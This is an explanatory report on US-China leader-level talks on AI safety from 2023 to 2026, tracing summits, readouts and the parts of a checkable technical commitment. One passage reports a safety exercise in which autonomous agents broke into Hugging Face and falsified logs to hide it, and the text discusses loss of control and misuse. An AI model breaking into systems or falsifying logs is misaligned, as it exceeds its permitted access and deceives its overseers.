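# US-China leader-level talks on AI safety and the technical commitments they can carry

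## Official channels, expert talks and what counts as a technical commitment

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable AI models, and since 2023 the two countries' presidents have discussed the dangers of AI at several summits. The most recent was in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the point.

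A promise made at a summit doesn't by itself change anyone's conduct, even if both presidents mean it. An officer who buys targeting software for either military still works from the same manual the next morning. To change the manual, someone has to order a revision, and someone else has to work out which decisions need a person and what that person must do. If the promise is meant to reassure the other country, both governments also need a way to verify the change.

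Bessent's words leave unclear which military decisions the agreement covers. In the interview, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes at length, he referred to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". A drone's choice of a single target falls under the first phrase but probably not the second. The Chinese wording was even more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

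### Who is in the room

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one talks are official talks between governments, at any rank from president to desk officer. Track two talks are unofficial and involve scholars, scientists and retired officials. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the terms in 1981. "Track 1.5" came to describe talks in which serving officials join outside experts in a private capacity.

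Track two dialogue on AI is active. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened experts on AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit those meetings with helping to prepare the official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings explained that the participants deliberately kept a low profile, partly to give the two governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. Track 1.5 meetings are more visible. In August 2026 Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing, and AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

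None of these people can commit a government to anything. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that runs such dialogues, concedes that they lack the authority of official negotiations, but values them for franker talk and for ideas that officials may later adopt. The dialogues also reveal misunderstandings early. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that while one group was drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, its American members slowly realised that their Chinese colleagues defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. Official negotiators who missed that difference might have signed a text that each side understood differently.

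### What each rank can authorise

Within track one, rank determines what a person may promise. The leader-level channel consists of contact between the two presidents, or between senior envoys who speak directly for them. It mainly produces mandates, which are leaders' instructions authorising officials to negotiate or act on a subject. Bessent has described the AI dialogue, the government talks on AI that the two countries agreed to hold in 2026, as the result of such a mandate. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying in a November speech that the United States set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction".

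A president can also give orders to the armed forces and settle disputes between ministries, which no lower official can do. But an American president cannot pass a law alone, and needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. Xi, who leads the ruling party and chairs its military commission, faces far weaker checks at home.

Mandates vary in strength. In the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit in Washington, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the presidents endorse what their trade teams had worked out and "give instructions" to implement it. The item on AI has no such phrase and records only an agreement to hold the AI dialogue and establish an incident channel, a line on which each government can warn the other of AI-related incidents. The difference in wording may only reflect drafting habit,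 but the AI officials still left with a topic to work on rather than the finished terms and order to implement them that the trade officials received.

Senior envoys can settle an agenda, trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and set up working groups, all within the mandate. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round of the AI dialogue in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed that round under the two countries' trade consultations. Both envoys are economic officials, so they must refer almost any technical question to someone else.

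In working-level talks, officials and government experts draft, define and carry out what their superiors have agreed. The US and Chinese militaries already do this routinely. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, their officers met in Shanghai to review a year's practice under the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and to pick the topics for 2027. Earlier that month, another military group had met in Washington to discuss, as China's defence ministry put it, how to deliver on what the presidents had agreed. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes both meetings. Officers at this rank can interpret a rule, report that a pilot broke it and propose better wording, but they would presumably need a new mandate to extend the rules to a new class of weapon.

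### The forms an agreement can take

Governments can record the same understanding in very different ways. The table runs from the loosest form to the tightest.

| Form | Whom it binds | How a side gets out | US-China example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken remark | Nobody in law; the speaker risks some embarrassment | Rewords it, or never repeats it | Bessent on CNBC, November 2026 |
| Separate readouts | Each government, politically, to its own text | Points to its own wording | The AI outcomes of September 2026 |
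| Joint statement | Both governments, politically, to the same text | Disowns it in public, or lets it lapse | The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 |
| Memorandum | Usually the ministries or militaries that sign; legal force depends on the text | Gives notice, or stops turning up | The planned military memorandum on crisis communication |
| Treaty | Both states in international law, including later governments | Withdraws formally, usually after a notice period | None on AI |

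A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. The American and Chinese readouts from September 2026 are so alike that officials must have worked out the wording together. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese list both give the purpose of the AI dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". There are small differences, however. The Americans wrote that the next exchange would occur "by" November, while the Chinese wrote "in" November. The two governments also use different names for the subject. Trump wants to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects" the American wording, while continuing to use its own.

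When each government issues its own text, a difference of one preposition will not cause a dispute if the text only schedules a meeting. If the same difference affected a demanding obligation, each government could cite its own text and claim to be in the right. A joint statement prevents this by committing both governments to the same wording. A memorandum usually also names the offices responsible and gives their staff something to review.

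A commitment's legal force is separate from its precision. Two states can sign a treaty to "cooperate" on AI safety that gives experts nothing to check, while an unsigned understanding might contain an exact number. States can also leave treaties, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow after giving six months' notice. Credibility is a third property. A commitment is credible if the other side has reason to trust it even when the state that made it would gain by breaking it.

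### The technology and who knows about it

An AI system is built around a trained program called a model. The model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others, including many of the leading Chinese developers, publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

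People who worry about catastrophe from such models usually have two kinds in mind, which *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, labels accidents and misuse. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen. The gravest kind of accident is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. A milder case of a system exceeding its limits has already happened. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

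Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that governments could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate strike, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese expert opinion after the May 2026 summit.

A government would want the system's logs to tell an accident from an attack, and in most cases a company has them. The states that bargained over missiles in the Cold War also owned them, whereas AI companies train the models, run most of the tests and are usually the first to notice when something goes wrong. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote shortly before the September summit that key expertise in both countries lies outside policy circles, in companies, universities and safety organisations, and that both governments were only beginning to recruit people who understand it. The consultant Paul Triolo told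 VOA that before either government can use the incident channel to warn the other, it needs domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents to it.

### The six parts of a technical commitment

A technical commitment is a promise specific enough that an expert could tell whether a government has kept it. It states whom it binds, what it covers, the threshold at which the obligation begins, how to measure that threshold, what the parties must do and by when, and how each side checks on the other.

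Two presidents could quickly agree that "each side will keep dangerous models from criminals". That wording is invented, but it is close to a real aim. Bessent said in May 2026 that the coming talks would try to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors".

"Each side" presumably means the two governments, but the models belong to companies, and a president's promise does not bind a company until a law, licence or contract does. The commitment therefore only partly identifies who must act, and it is even less clear about what it covers. "Models" might mean the weights, access to a paid service, or both. It might include open-weight models already on thousands of private computers, which nobody can recall. Each country would also define "criminals" by its own criminal law, and Beijing would include some people whom Washington would call dissidents.

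The word "dangerous" is used where a capability threshold is needed, meaning a defined level of ability or computing power at which a duty or limit begins to apply. Who carries the burden depends on the level chosen. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. If the standard is how reliably a model refuses such requests, Kimi K2.5 may count as dangerous and a more capable American model may not, but the order could easily reverse if the standard is raw ability with the safeguards removed.

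The sentence includes no way to measure any of this. Someone would have to choose the questions, decide whether testers may switch off the safeguards, and run the test. The choice of tester is political as well as technical. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has written that China would not accept assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone. "Keep from" doesn't specify an action. It could mean withholding weights, checking customers' identities, guarding servers against thieves, or all of these. The sentence also has no date and no provision for verification, which is how one side checks that the other is keeping a promise.

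This version of the same idea fills the gaps, again with invented details. From July 1, 2027, each government will forbid companies under its jurisdiction to publish the weights of any new model that scores above 60 percent on an agreed test of how much it helps users make pathogens, run with its safeguards off. Companies will send their results to their national regulator 30 days before release. Each year a joint team will repeat the test on two of each country's models, chosen by the other country.

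An expert could tell whether a government had kept that promise. It is also much narrower, and does not cover cyberattacks, paid access or models already in circulation. The 60 percent figure has to come from people who have run such tests and know what that score means in a laboratory. But they could not settle the whole text themselves. A ban on publishing weights would restrict China more, because its companies publish more of them, and only someone with authority over other subjects, such as chips or tariffs, could offer Beijing anything in return.

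Observers disagree about where to begin. One camp wants the presidents to commit first, arguing that officials will not risk serious talks with a rival unless they have a mandate and political protection (Kimmel calls this "top-cover"). Sceptics hold that leaders can make and break promises on AI with little consequence, so neither government should rely on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that government technical experts should compare their methods for testing and controlling models, without bargaining over outcomes.

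## What the two governments have agreed on AI, from 2023 to 2026

The two governments' short record of agreement on AI begins on November 15, 2023, when Joe Biden received Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The presidents had not met for a year, and they had more pressing business than AI, above all reopening the military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022. In its one sentence on AI, the White House said the presidents had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between the governments. Press reports before the summit had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government announced one.

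At Woodside, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI but set no date and named nobody to lead them. In late April 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, announced in Beijing that the first talks would take place within weeks. The two delegations met in Geneva on May 14, six months after Woodside.

### Geneva, May 2024

Washington sent Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Beijing sent Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. That department does not usually handle technical negotiations on AI, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article that summarises both governments' readouts. The Chinese agencies with more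 technical knowledge, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, attended in supporting roles.

The Americans treated the meeting as a way to manage risk. They wanted to keep communication open on AI safety, and they complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Their readout included no examples of misuse, though Geopolitechs assumes they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as the two countries had once used climate talks. They also objected to American export controls on AI chips and proposed that the United Nations take the central role in governing AI. The Americans did not endorse the UN proposal, and were wary even of the words "rules" and "standards".

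Both governments described the day politely and said they wanted to continue. They issued no joint statement and announced no project.

Later accounts disagree about whether Geneva was a meeting on military AI. The two readouts, as Geopolitechs summarises them, don't support that description. They cover risk, safety, misuse, global governance and chip controls. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) gives a similar list from the Chinese side: the risks of the technology, global governance and "issues of mutual concern", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Before the meeting, an American official had told reporters that Washington was worried about China's use of AI in its armed forces as well as in civilian life, so the subject may well have come up. But these were general talks on AI risk, and neither side published anything that makes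 weapons their main subject.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks stalled because of the make-up of the delegations, and urge both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts in future. What is known of the two teams fits that explanation. The Americans sent specialists in technology and security, while China sent a diplomat whose job was relations with America. Such an official can state China's view on chips or the UN, but is not equipped to compare methods for testing a model.

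The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because evidently neither government had given up on the talks. When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time. But the American election was ten weeks away, and no second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

### Lima, Busan and the two-year gap

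At their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing that agreement. This is possible, but the Geneva readouts do not mention it, and senior advisers on both sides had other chances to work on the wording that year.

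Then official talks on AI stopped. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied. After Trump returned to office, Geopolitechs writes, the US government stayed lukewarm about the talks, and the two countries negotiated over chips and computing power instead. Many people had expected him to revive the talks.

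Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term on October 30, 2025, in Busan, South Korea, during a trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opens with Chinese promises to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chipmakers, but none on AI safety. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with telecoms fraud and infectious diseases, but nothing followed from the remark for half a year.

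The tariff truce that the presidents agreed on in Busan affected the AI talks indirectly, by keeping Bessent's and He Lifeng's negotiating teams in regular contact. In September 2026 those teams took on AI as well.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld a powerful new model named Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a news report from the week after the Beijing summit, says the model drew attention to AI as a cybersecurity threat. The two rivals could discuss this kind of threat because, although each wants to have the best models, neither gains if a criminal gang gets one that can break into banks and hospitals anywhere.

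Bessent himself connected the talks to Mythos in a CNBC interview during the summit, which Geopolitechs transcribes. Discussing how the United States would handle the AI revolution, he described the "step function jump" in ability that Mythos represented, predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google, and then immediately said that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said the aim was a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting these models.

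Mythos also entered the Chinese debate. In a May 13 essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the model as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. But some influential Chinese figures had wanted talks before that. *China-US launch AI dialogue* records that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for reviving the official dialogue, and that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at Munich in February. So Mythos probably did more to change minds in Washington, which had been reluctant, than in Beijing. Neither government has published an account of how it decided, and the truce and the exchange of state visits would have made talks easier even without Mythos.

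The presidents met in Beijing from May 13 to 15. Their agreement on AI has no common text, and the two governments disclosed it in different ways. The White House issued its own list of the summit's results on May 17, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On May 19, in answer to a reporter's question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. His answer, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no subject narrower than the development and governance of AI. After Guo's briefing, Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced a dialogue.

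The American account is available only from television. Bessent counted the planned talks on AI "protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails but that it was hard to set any while the two countries were competing. The Chinese announcement was compatible with both Bessent's remarks, which implied negotiations on keeping powerful models away from criminals, and Trump's, which suggested that there might be no guardrails at all.

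Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start. In July Reuters reported plans for a September meeting, and four of its sources said Bessent would lead the US side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo told Reuters he expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The mood was not especially friendly. After a hacking incident linked to China, the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to switch off worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

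### New York, and why finance officials lead the AI dialogue

On September 20, 2026, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, Bessent and He met at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. They discussed AI, tariffs and critical minerals for several hours, and left their working groups to continue the next day. The Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網 reported the meeting in *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*. Bessent announced afterwards that the two sides had agreed to set up the AI dialogue, and said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

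The next morning Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would next discuss protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are". He suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, particularly in cyberspace. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports the interview, in which he also said that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On that description, the two sides had not yet agreed on which dangers to worry about or what to do about them.

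China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times. That claim is consistent with the two governments having already discussed AI in Geneva. New York was the eighth round of the consultations, and AI was a new item on the agenda.

Neither government has publicly explained why the AI talks were placed in the trade channel, but several circumstances may explain the choice. The trade channel was working. Its two leaders met often and could speak for their presidents, whereas the channel between the National Security Council and State Department and China's foreign ministry had produced one meeting on AI in 2024 and then lapsed. Bessent had also made AI part of his job. He announced the talks in May, and at the time he described the leading American AI companies as good partners of the government.

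Trade officials are still an odd choice to run the AI dialogue. In May the presidents had created a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, took the phrase to mean that both governments wanted to keep AI and advanced chips out of those trade negotiations. By September, the officials negotiating tariffs had also taken charge of the AI dialogue. The presidents' lists of results from that month don't treat AI as a trade matter. The White House put it under a heading about making the world safer for Americans, separate from the trade boards, and the Chinese government listed it as a separate numbered item.

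The arrangement has so far kept chips out of the AI talks. At Geneva, the Chinese objected strongly to American export controls. In New York, export controls did not come up in the discussion of AI, according to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Sun had recommended separating the subjects in May, telling AFP that leaving chips to other meetings might improve the atmosphere. Because Bessent and He are in charge of both subjects, each side can raise chips separately on the same day and no longer has to use a meeting on AI safety to do so.

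The choice of leaders also corrects part of what went wrong at Geneva. Economic envoys of similar standing now lead the two sides, and both can get an answer from their president. Neither government has published a list of its delegation, so it is unclear whether either includes anyone who can explain how to test a model.

### The September texts side by side

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from September 23 to 25, when public alarm about AI was unusually high. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and the heads of several such companies had called for stricter regulation. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, reports that Trump and the Chinese leadership both dismissed the idea of deliberately restricting AI at first, but that the tone then softened.

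The White House published its list of results late on Friday, September 25, as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's foreign ministry posted its own list in English the next day. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the White House text, including everything on AI. The table compares the two September texts with what each government had made public in May.

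| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks, May | No formal announcement; Bessent spoke on CNBC of a "protocol" | The two heads of state agreed to hold a dialogue between governments |
| AI dialogue, September | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
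| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item; "AI" throughout |
| Military crisis communication | Not among the items that Tulsa Today reprints | The militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump argued for talks between the United States, Russia and China | No such item |

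The two texts agree on all the substantive points about AI, but there are very few of them. The Chinese foreign ministry's list covers AI in three sentences. The texts directly conflict only over the name, because the White House claimed that both leaders had adopted Trump's term.

The negotiators settled on "risks and benefits" as the subject of the dialogue, a phrase broad enough to cover any AI topic, although both governments had raised a more specific concern about people using AI to do harm. That week Bessent had talked about protocols, uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. Xi told Trump on September 24 that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to the Chinese account quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. An official could have used this shared concern to draft a sentence naming misuse as the dialogue's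 first subject.

Trump's position may explain it. Before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A promise to exchange views restricts nobody, so it was consistent with that wish. The incident channel requires slightly more of both governments, since one of them would at some point have to admit to a problem. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what a notification would contain.

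China still held the position it took to Geneva. On September 28, a reporter asked Guo whether the AI dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said China was willing to keep talking to the United States and that the UN should be the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

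In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Testing before release is the most technical subject that either government has publicly proposed for these talks, but it was an American official's expectation, and the September texts do not include it.

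The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump added to Bessent's account of the understanding on military decisions. He spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "reasonable regulations", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He did not specify any guardrail or regulation in either remark.

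Both governments had promised to hold the next round of the AI dialogue in November. UDN later reported that they had confirmed November 27, a separate date from the Shenzhen summit, and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda, participants and topics. In September, The Korea Times had taken the promise to refer to the summit, and Bessent had also named Shenzhen.

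By December 5 there was no public report that the round had taken place, and neither government is known to have announced a result, a postponement or a cancellation. The officials may have met quietly, or discussed the subject in Shenzhen and counted that as the promised exchange. The date comes from one news outlet and would have been awkward for the Americans because it was the day after Thanksgiving.

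Trade tensions also rose that week. On Wednesday, November 25, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including a 20 percent rate for China. The next day, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to return to dialogue and reserved the right to take countermeasures. VOA (2026) reports both moves without mentioning AI. There is no evidence that the dispute delayed the talks, but the same two envoys would have had to handle both. The tariff truce that keeps them talking expires on January 10, 2027.

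UDN gives a looser version of the September promise, in which the two sides agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter. That would give them until December 31, but a December meeting would be late under the published texts.

Trump and Xi are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that both presidents confirmed the meeting in September, and at the end of November VOA still expected Xi to attend. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government has published an agenda for AI.

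### How much of each agreement is public

The table below checks every outcome on AI since 2023 for the six parts of a technical commitment. "Partly" means the published text mentions the part but is too general for an expert to apply. The Geneva and Busan meetings have no rows because neither produced a published agreement on AI.

The September promise of another exchange comes closest to being checkable, since it has a deadline and the two governments only have to talk. Checking it means finding out whether they met, which takes no threshold or measurement, but nobody outside the two governments can yet tell whether they kept the promise.

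| Outcome | Whom it binds | What it covers | Threshold | How to measure it | What to do, and by when | How each side checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023: talks on AI risk | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly; no date | No |
| Lima, 2024: human control of nuclear use | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly; no steps or date | No |
| Beijing, May 2026: a dialogue between governments | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly; no date | No |
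| Washington, September 2026: next exchange of the AI dialogue | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Not needed | Yes; "by" or "in" November | No |
| Washington, September 2026: incident channel | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly; no date | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in military decisions | Partly; spoken by one side | Partly | No | No | Partly; no steps or date | No |

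## The view that leaders must commit first

In October 2023, a month before the Woodside summit, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately. Kissinger had negotiated with Moscow and Beijing for Richard Nixon, and Allison, a Harvard political scientist, was known for a study of the Cuban missile crisis. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) proposed that each president explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. The presidents would then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists to prepare them for the next round of talks, and formal negotiations would come later.

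They wanted to start with leaders partly because arms control had developed over decades, and they thought AI was moving too fast for negotiations of that length. They also expected AI companies, which were racing one another, to give too little weight to national interests.

People who hold this view can accept that the agreements since 2023 contain almost nothing an expert could check, because they see the agreements as a way to get other people working on the content. Their argument has three premises. Only a president can commit the armed forces, the ministries and the companies at the same time. Officials, especially Chinese ones, won't go beyond their instructions. And a promise that a leader makes in public or in person is harder to break.

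Supporters of this view can point to 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see a "trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability. Six months later, the presidents reached their nuclear agreement in Lima. China had never made such a statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could do something on AI at all.

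The presidents may not deserve all the credit. Kimmel mentions that the two governments had launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so officials had presumably done some of the preparation.

Several writers want to build on the Lima statement. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending it "horizontally" to Britain, France, Russia and the UN, and "vertically" into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines within those systems. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) urged Trump to get Xi's pledge in writing and make it verifiable. Harder work on shared testing standards, crisis hotlines and limits on AI in battle management would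 follow. The commentary concedes that Beijing can't be trusted, but argues that a written rule is better than none.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo's hope for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines around a wider list of issues: AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Experts could draft these red lines. But drawing one means warning the other government of consequences, which in practice no cyber specialist or treasury official can promise on behalf of a whole state.

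### What each president can order

An American president can do a good deal without Congress. As commander in chief, the president can order the armed forces to keep a person involved in a given decision, and the Pentagon then writes the directives. The president can also send officials to negotiate and can conclude an executive agreement, an international agreement made without Senate approval. Such an agreement cannot supply money or legal powers that Congress has withheld.

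The president's reach over companies depends on laws that Congress has already passed. In June 2026, export law was enough to support a government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted the controls on Fable but, as of July, still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

That order concerned foreigners' access. A president would have weaker legal grounds for enforcing a promise to Xi that every American company would test its models for safety before releasing them at home. Biden came closest to such a mandate in October 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office. Any Chinese negotiator will remember that the next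 president can revoke an American promise that rests on executive power.

A promise that touched both AI safety and chips would also need the president to settle disputes between departments. In November Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to The Straits Times.

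Xi has more power over companies than Trump does, and a regulator through which to use it. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, already requires companies to register models and test them before deployment. The regulator built those rules mainly to control political content. Over roughly the past two years it has also turned to other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, and in 2025 two bodies under it published a risk framework that discusses loss of human control at length. If Xi promised that Chinese companies would test for a particular danger, the regulator could add it to tests that companies already have to pass.

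The first premise is largely right about joint commitments but weaker about safety in general, because neither country needed a summit to write its existing rules. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the most important measures to remain domestic, at least for now, and doubts that either government will act because the other has promised to do the same.

### How a mandate reaches officials

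In Washington, White House staff usually pass the president's mandate to the departments. They did so before the Geneva meeting, which the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) traced to the Woodside summit. Under Trump the process is shorter and more personal. Bessent, a cabinet member with direct access to the president, announces and runs the talks.

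In Beijing, the party ranks above the ministries. Commissions of senior party leaders set the direction, and a government body often doubles as a commission's office. The internet regulator, for example, is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the science ministry houses the office of a similar commission on science and technology. According to Sheehan, foreigners find this system hard to deal with because the officials who have experience talking to Americans often lack power, while more powerful people are often inexperienced in such talks or reluctant to hold them.

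Chinese officials who deal with Americans therefore need something from above to cite, usually the "consensus" of the two heads of state. When He Lifeng spoke to Bessent by video in December 2025, the state news agency said they discussed how to implement the consensus the leaders had reached in Busan and in a later phone call, under the leaders' "strategic guidance" (carried in Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2025). Global Times used nearly the same wording for the New York talks of September 2026, which included AI. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, in the party newspaper People's Daily, called joint work on AI a step towards implementing the leaders' consensus.

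Insisting that leaders commit first protects Chinese officials. An official who discusses model testing with the American treasury secretary could look naive at home, or worse. But if Xi has agreed to a dialogue on AI, the official is carrying out Xi's policy. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) accordingly gives presidential diplomacy an "irreplaceable strategic guiding role" in the relationship.

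But Chinese officials use the phrase as readily for soybeans and tariffs as for AI, so its appearance doesn't prove that anyone has received a specific instruction. According to the same Fudan article, the "high-level consensus remains" even after the Biden-era talks lapsed. So for two years Chinese officials could cite a consensus but had no American counterpart to talk to. At Geneva they had both, and they still mostly argued about chips. Chinese officials seem to need a mandate to negotiate, but a mandate clearly isn't enough.

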